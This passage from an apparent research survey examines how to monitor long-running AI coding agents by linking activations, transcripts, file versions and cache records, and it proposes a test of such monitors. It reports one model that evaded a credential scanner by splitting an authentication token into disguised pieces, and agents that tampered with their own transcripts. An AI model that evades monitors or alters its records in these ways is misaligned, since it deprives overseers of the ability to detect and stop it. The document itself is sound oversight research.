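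The researchers then taught a model made-up facts about made-up people. Neither method recovered any of these facts from its activations. In a later test with more people, they taught the facts only to the model that wrote the descriptions, not to the model being described. The describing model's answers were right 12–50% of the time. Some of these could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a faithful description should not have contained the facts at all. A supervisor who asked such a tool about step 4 might likewise get the describing model's idea of what coding agents usually do.

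Karvonen and colleagues tested newer tools on behavior that arose without special training. In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

From thousands of such experiments they made a test. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to estimate the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools:

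- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of each activation vector; or
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into labelled features.

On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808–0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 did not improve with the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

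The tools changed 8–16% of Opus's predictions. In one case, Gemma had misexplained a piece of code, and the descriptions correctly suggested that it was repeating a memorised explanation instead of reading the surrounding text. In another, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from an unrelated tool's default setting. Because xqc is a well-known streamer, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

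The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior but hardly ever connected them. Of 479 edits that changed the behavior, the descriptions explicitly stated the connection for three.

These findings are compatible with the small gain that Oldfield and colleagues report. Their monitors learned from thousands of labelled examples of a single question, while Opus had to interpret a general-purpose tool's output for a different behavior each time. The missing information might be in the activations but not in the descriptions, a possibility that Karvonen and colleagues leave open.

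### What a text reader can miss

The best evidence that activations tell a monitor more than the transcript does comes from models trained to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues cite several studies in which the same kinds of tools clearly helped with such models. One model had learned to keep a word secret. Its activations at the start of a reply revealed concepts that appeared nowhere in the conversation, and investigators could find the word among them.

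That resembles an agent with a plan it has not written down. But this kind of narrow training leaves unusual traces in a model's activations that a plan formed during ordinary work may not leave. In most of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, the cause was a feature of the prompt, which the text reader could also examine.

Activations can also reveal a cause that a reader might have guessed from the text. In one published case, a calculator tool returned a wrong answer, and the model gave the right one without mentioning the discrepancy. A natural-language autoencoder indicated that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behavior to two older Claude models, and both proposed this explanation first in all ten attempts. Activations could still help confirm such a guess, which text alone may not do.

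### Longer transcripts

Text monitors become less accurate as the transcript grows, which matters for agents. Oldfield and colleagues, citing work by Martin and Roger, call this problem "context rot".

*StepShield* (2026) measured how well monitors catch an agent's misbehavior early enough to intervene. A language model that read the transcript scored 0.71 on runs of 3–8 steps, 0.59 on 9–14 steps and 0.47 on 15–20 steps. Three other detectors also did worse on longer runs, one falling from 0.34 to 0.18. Long runs may therefore be harder for reasons other than the amount of text.

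A separate test varied how much of the history the language model received.

| Steps included | Early-intervention score | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 0.52 | 510 ms |
| With the 3 preceding steps | 0.56 | 620 ms |
| With the 5 preceding steps | 0.59 | 710 ms |
| With all preceding steps | 0.55 | 850 ms |

More history helped up to a point, after which irrelevant early steps seem to have made the monitor perform worse, though the differences are small. A five-step window could also be too short for monitoring the renaming agent, because the exception for incoming messages may have entered the plan long before the agent breaks it.

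Length makes it especially hard to find where a run went wrong. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models judged individual steps in agents' runs. On the longest quarter of the runs, their accuracy in locating the first error fell more than their accuracy on steps in general. The leading models lost less accuracy than small open ones. A version of Gemini that reasoned before judging stayed fairly stable, while one that did not reason lost a good deal of accuracy.

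Activation monitors can also fail on long inputs, as Kramár and colleagues' probes did when they averaged over all tokens. Oldfield and colleagues limited interactions to about 6,000 tokens and leave open whether their adapters would handle longer ones better.

Even where a monitor that reads activations is no more accurate than one that reads the transcript, it may be worth using because it needs less computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) notes that a separate language model adds a lot of computation to every request it checks, while a probe reuses activations the network has already computed. The paper describes systems in which a probe handles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. In a long coding run, a probe could check every call, and the language model would read only the calls the probe could not settle.

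## What would a monitor of activations, text and external storage have to record and connect?

If a colleague edits the agent's plan in plan.md, probes and transcripts can't reveal the change until the agent rereads the file. Software that watches the folder can detect the edit, but not whether the agent will read the new text or follow it. A monitor that combines all three sources therefore needs to connect them by recording which version of the plan the model read, at which tokens, and before which command.

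### What to record

Two recent systems cover much of what happens outside the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines a log entry for each point at which an agent's state moves from one place to another, such as a tool result entering the context, compaction, or the handoff of a task to a sub-agent. The scaffold writes the entries, and each includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short code computed from its content. Changing an entry changes its hash, so later tampering with the log is detectable.

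*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system, a research assistant that scientists can already use. Its log lists every tool call, the model in use, and a hash of each file the call read or wrote.

Neither system records activations. The table lists what a combined monitor would need and how much of it exists.

| Record | What can go wrong without it | What exists |
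|---|---|---|
| Exact tokens and model version for each call | A replay produces activations that never occurred | Brueckner and colleagues log the model; operators often lack the exact tokens |
| Version of each file at every read and write | An old copy of the plan passes for the current one | Implemented by Brueckner and colleagues, with some gaps |
| Process logs | A script skips a file and still prints "done" | Brueckner and colleagues compare the folder before and after each command |
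| What the server did with the cache | Deleted text continues to influence the model | Shah and Kathrotia log cache identifiers at rollbacks, in a prototype |
| Activations, or everything needed to recompute them | Only text and files are available | Research experiments only |
| Links from stored items to the tokens where the model read them | Nobody can tell which version the model read | Shah and Kathrotia link pieces of text, but not token positions |

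A monitor would need activations, token positions and a cache record at each compaction, though this is an inference from the experiments on probes and cached values. No published agent log appears to include all three.

*Aborted but Not Forgotten*, a 2026 study, gives a reason to log the cache. In the study, an agent abandoned a line of work, but the server kept the cached values from that work. The agent's next decision changed in 25 of 63 comparisons, even though the model received identical tokens either way. Rebuilding the cache removed the effect in all 63.

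Shah and Kathrotia tested their log on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. Tracing entries backwards through the full log identified the step responsible in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% using a log of tool calls alone. Removing the links between pieces of text from the full log reduced its score to 48.3%, while removing approvals and cache identifiers instead reduced it to 65.0%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the log entries that expose them, so real failures would probably be harder to trace. Each log entry averaged 524 bytes and usually took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write.

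Shell commands are harder to log than direct edits because a command can change any file. Brueckner and colleagues compare the working folder before and after each command, then label each resulting link "observed" if their program detected the change and no other action could have caused it, "inferred" if another action might have, and "declared" if the model's output is the only evidence for it. For rename.py, this comparison would list the 22 changed files but not the loop counter or the order of the changes. Older tools that trace which files a program opens while it runs could supply some of this missing information.

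### The renaming task as linked records

Suppose the agent rewrites step 4 after the failed test, and its next command is "python rename.py". A combined monitor might hold the following records, in which the call and token numbers are invented for this example.

| Record | Event | In the model | Outside the model | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent writes the plan | Call 3, output | plan.md, version 1 | The user's request |
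| 2 | The agent writes the script | Call 5, output | rename.py, version 1 | Record 1 |
| 3 | The script runs until a test fails on file 23 | Call 6, command | Process 1, running version 1 of rename.py; progress.json at 22 | Record 2 |
| 4 | The scaffold adds the test output to the prompt | Call 7, input tokens 9,100–9,480 | Saved output of process 1 | Record 3 |
| 5 | The agent rewrites step 4 | Call 7, output tokens 9,700–9,790, with activations | plan.md, version 2 | Records 1 and 4 |
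| 6 | The agent runs the script again | Call 8, command, with activations | Process 2, about to run version 1 of rename.py | Records 2 and 5 |

The monitor can follow the links backwards from the last command. Process 2 is about to run a script that the agent wrote before it revised the plan. The monitor can detect this just by comparing the versions, and the scaffold could pause the command before it runs. Record 5 leads back to the test output, which was in the model's input when it rewrote step 4, and record 3 identifies the process that produced that output.

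These links show that the model had the test output, but not that the output caused the revision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, also separates what influenced an action from what justifies it, since a false note can cause an action without justifying it. If the reasoning trace mentions file 23, that is some evidence of influence. Someone with access to the model could test this further by repeating call 7 without the test output, much as in replay pairing, and checking whether the agent still rewrites step 4.

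Activations could help explain the last command. If a probe indicates that the agent is trying to follow the new rule, the agent has probably forgotten to update the script. If the probe indicates that it is trying to follow the old rule, the agent may have revised the plan without intending to follow it. The text of the command is the same in both cases. Nobody has yet trained and tested such a probe.

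A monitor with only the transcript would have the failed test, the new step 4 and the command, but not the version of the script that the command runs. A careful reader might notice that the agent never edited rename.py, but could not tell whether a colleague had already corrected the script, which would make the command safe.

From activations alone, the monitor might detect that the agent has registered a failure and is about to run something, but it could not connect either finding to a file version or to the process that failed.

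File and process logs would contain the failed test, the new plan and the old script. They would not show whether the test output reached the model or which rule the agent was trying to follow. The logs could be identical if the agent had revised step 4 for some other reason.

### Parts that already exist

When a log has no identifiers, software can estimate where a sentence came from by comparing texts. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does this without access to the model. For each sentence the agent writes, the program finds the stretch of words in each context document that is closest in meaning, then picks the document with the best match. The weaker the match, the more of the sentence it attributes to the model's own knowledge.

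The program classified each sentence as coming mainly from the user's prompt, a web page or the model itself. It classified 66–79% of sentences correctly, depending on the model that wrote them, and 55–63% in longer sessions assembled from the same material. The reference labels come from only 71 Chinese sentences. In the assembled sessions, the program took one to two seconds per turn on a graphics processor. On a server without one, the largest job took nearly three minutes, which is too long for a monitor that has to act before the next command.

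Hou and colleagues also used the program to detect documents that an agent had stopped using. In ten artificial sessions that changed topic halfway, it never flagged a document still in use, but it detected only 30% of the abandoned ones. The old step 4 would be a difficult case because it differs from the new one only by an exception. The new step 4 is in both plan.md and the agent's own message, and comparing wording cannot show which copy the model relied on, whereas identifiers recorded at read-back would.

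Other software looks for patterns in the order of an agent's actions. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each message to a type, such as "search", "edit" or "run". From many past runs they build an automaton, a diagram with one state for each type, plus a starting state, and arrows for the transitions that occur. Across 12 datasets, the diagrams had between 7 and 43 states. The frequency of each arrow gives an average surprise for a new run,

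−(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | aₜ₋₁),

where aₜ is the type of message t and T is the number of messages. A run full of unusual transitions has a high value.

Classifiers that combined this value with others, such as message length and error rate, predicted whether a run would fail. Their AUROC was 0.80 for SWE-agent, which fixes software, and reached 0.94 on telecom support tasks. Some of this performance may come from recognising difficult tasks, the problem Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues identified.

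A simpler rule flagged failing SWE-agent runs about a third of the way through, with an F1 score of 0.904. But flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed. When Cho and colleagues instead ranked the runs by risk after the first quarter of each run, the AUROC was 0.66.

An automaton with these types would treat "edit, then run" as the same transition whether the agent had edited rename.py or only plan.md. On the customer service tasks, one automaton built from the runs of four models fitted each model perfectly, which suggests that it mostly reflects the tools and tasks. Such an automaton could flag a run for closer inspection, but it contains no information about which rule the agent is following.

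A monitor that checks for many possible plans and actions also needs probes that barely slow the model down. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of their small classifiers at once alongside Gemma-2-9B. Each is a logical rule such as "feature 1 or feature 2, but not feature 3". The server kept 97–98% of its normal speed and at least 99.8% of its space for cached keys and values. With the same number of larger probes that also read all layers and tokens, speed fell to 66–81% of normal.

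The small classifiers add little overhead because the server keeps only a few bits and counters for each feature as the text grows. All 1,000 together needed about one kilobyte of memory per request, while the larger probes needed 439–588 kilobytes. Many of the classifiers in this speed test were synthetic, made only to measure overhead.

In separate tests on 24 tasks, the small classifiers averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary activation probes. The classifiers did well on tasks that depend on what a text mentions, such as spam detection, and worse on tasks that depend on how two parts of a text relate. Checking whether a command fits the revised step 4 also depends on how two parts of a text relate. These tests used fixed texts, so nobody knows how accurate the classifiers would be on a working agent.

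### Storing activations or computing them again

Suppose a model has 36 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, about the size of Qwen3-8B, and the server stores each number in 16 bits, or two bytes. For a run of 200,000 tokens, the vectors from one layer take up

200,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.6 GB.

| What the monitor keeps for the run | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| 1,000 log entries of the kind Shah and Kathrotia use | 0.5 MB |
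| The text | Under 1 MB |
| One vector from every layer before each of 300 actions | 88 MB |
| One layer, all tokens | 1.6 GB |
| The key-value cache, with Qwen3-8B's dimensions | 29 GB |
| All 36 layers, all tokens | 59 GB |

The size of the activation record depends mainly on how many tokens the model processes, not how many calls it receives, because a server that reuses its cache does not process old tokens again. Each compaction adds to the record because the server must compute new activations for the remaining text.

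Keeping only the activation vectors before each action takes little storage, but it limits later analysis. In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' comparison, probes that read only the last token performed worst. A monitor could also keep the highest value of each vector entry over the whole call. This would double storage from 88 MB to 176 MB, still far less than keeping the vectors for every token.

Instead of storing activations, a provider can save the exact tokens and recompute the activations when someone needs them. The model can process the saved tokens in parallel, much faster than it first generated them. The provider must also keep the weights of every model version it used and a record of anything it deleted from the context. If the agent compacted its context three times, the provider has to replay four stretches of the run separately.

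Recomputing activations from saved tokens is more reliable than running the agent again, because the model doesn't have to choose the tokens again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that hosted models can produce different text from the same prompt even at a setting meant to remove randomness. A local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed repeated its output exactly. Recomputation still introduces small rounding differences, but Oldfield and colleagues' monitors did almost equally well with a live cache and a recomputed one.

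A replay after the run comes too late to stop a command, so a provider could run low-compute probes during the run. It could keep the activation vectors from around file reads and commands for a few weeks, and store the tokens and log entries for longer. If something went wrong, it could recompute the other activations.

### What developers report doing

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model once tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a code that grants access. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran, so each step could look acceptable by itself.

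OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can continue the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The post gives no detection or false-alarm rates. OpenAI also notes that the model might not misbehave the same way in a replay, partly because the environments could not be reconstructed perfectly.

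The post does not mention activations or file versions among the monitor's inputs. Google's probes for Gemini read activations, but neither company describes a monitor that links activations to the files an agent has read.

### Obstacles

With a hosted model, the provider has the activations and the operator usually has the files, so one of them has to share data with the other to connect the two. The provider could return probe scores with each response, or the operator could send file hashes with each request. From a hash, the provider could tell that plan.md had changed since the model last read it, but not what had changed. The operator also can't access the cache. If the provider hides it, the scaffold in Shah and Kathrotia's design records that it is hidden and, after a rollback, re-sends the prompt in a way that forces the server to start afresh.

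Monitoring is harder when sub-agents run on different models. Their activation vectors may differ in length, and even vectors of equal length encode information differently, so each model needs its own probes. The monitor then has to connect the probes' readings through the messages that the agents exchange. Brueckner and colleagues' program reconstructs sub-agents' actions afterwards from the sub-agents' own records, so a file may have changed again before the program computes its hash.

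Some tools cannot be replayed faithfully. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-ran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. With the documented settings, only 42 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised the number to 68.

Most of the mismatches were minor differences in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login. But in four runs, all the output matched while the contents of the database differed. In another, the database matched too, but the random-number generator was in a different state, so it held working state that was missing from the transcript, files and database. When Liu and Lu then made the same request in both versions, the responses were identical but the database changed in different ways.

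If the monitor saves every tool result, it can recompute the model's activations without running the tool again, but the saved results do not show what would have happened after a different command. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) similarly notes that running an agent against saved tool responses tests something different from running it against live data that has since changed.

The operator cannot read other stored content, such as OpenAI's encrypted compaction items. The operator can record when the scaffold sent an item and whether it changed, but only the provider can decrypt it. If an agent saved raw activation vectors as its notes, even the provider would have no text to read.

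Complete records can also expose passwords and personal data. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a recorder that removes such data before saving anything. But removing a password from a prompt changes its token sequence, so recomputing from the saved prompt would not give the original activations. The provider would have to keep the full prompt in a protected store, or save the activations it expects to need before removing anything.

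Finally, an agent may interfere with the records, as some agents in the Hugging Face attack did with their transcripts. This is why Shah and Kathrotia have the scaffold write the log to a store that the agent cannot change. They acknowledge that an agent could still act through a channel the scaffold doesn't log. Wang and colleagues found that few systems report any protection against tampering, and that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain of records.

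### A test with a plan revised only in a file

None of this shows that a combined monitor would predict an agent's actions better than a simpler one. Researchers could test this by changing a plan in a file without mentioning the change in the conversation, then comparing how well different monitors predict what the agent does next.

Researchers would need several hundred coding tasks and an open model, so that they could save its activations. In each task, the agent would write a plan and start a script. The researchers would then copy the whole state, including the conversation, the folder and the running process, into two branches. A separate program would add "leave the billing folder alone" to step 4 of plan.md in one branch and a harmless remark of the same length in the other. The agent would then continue in both branches, sometimes rereading the plan and sometimes not.

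The monitors would have to predict whether the agent was about to change a file that the current plan told it to leave alone. The changes to the files would provide the labels, so the researchers would not have to guess the agent's intentions. Four monitors would train on the same labelled runs:

- one with only the activations;
- one with only the transcript;
- one with the transcript and all file versions and process logs; and
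- one with all of these sources.

The comparison needs a monitor that reads the transcript and files but not the activations. Otherwise, the combined monitor might do better only because it can read plan.md, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the improvement to the activations.

Until the agent rereads the plan, a monitor can tell whether the billing folder is off limits only from the file versions. Activations might still be useful, for example if a probe can detect that the agent is about to run its script without rereading the plan.

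After the agent rereads the plan, the transcript contains both versions of step 4. Researchers can then test whether activations help predict which version the agent will follow. They should report separate results for before the agent rereads the plan, after it does, and after compaction has replaced both versions with a summary.

For a fair comparison, every monitor should have the same false-alarm rate, such as 1% of the runs in which the agent breaks no rule. The researchers would set each alarm threshold on tasks not used in the test, then measure how many violations each monitor catches before the command runs. The rate has to apply to whole runs because false alarms add up across calls and tokens. The test also needs many harmless runs to estimate this rate precisely. Even with 1,000, a monitor that raised ten false alarms could have a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

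If the combined monitor caught no more violations than the one with transcript and files, a supervisor of such an agent would not need activations for this purpose. That outcome is plausible because Mouseli and Moayedi's word-based classifier did about as well as their probes. Oldfield and colleagues' small advantage for the original context is weak evidence against it, but their agent kept no files.

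The researchers could also run a version that changes rename.py instead of plan.md. Once the agent has issued "python rename.py", the outcome depends on the script, so activations should not improve on predictions made from the file record. If they appeared to help, the researchers would need to check the test for a mistake, such as including runs of the same task in both training and test data.
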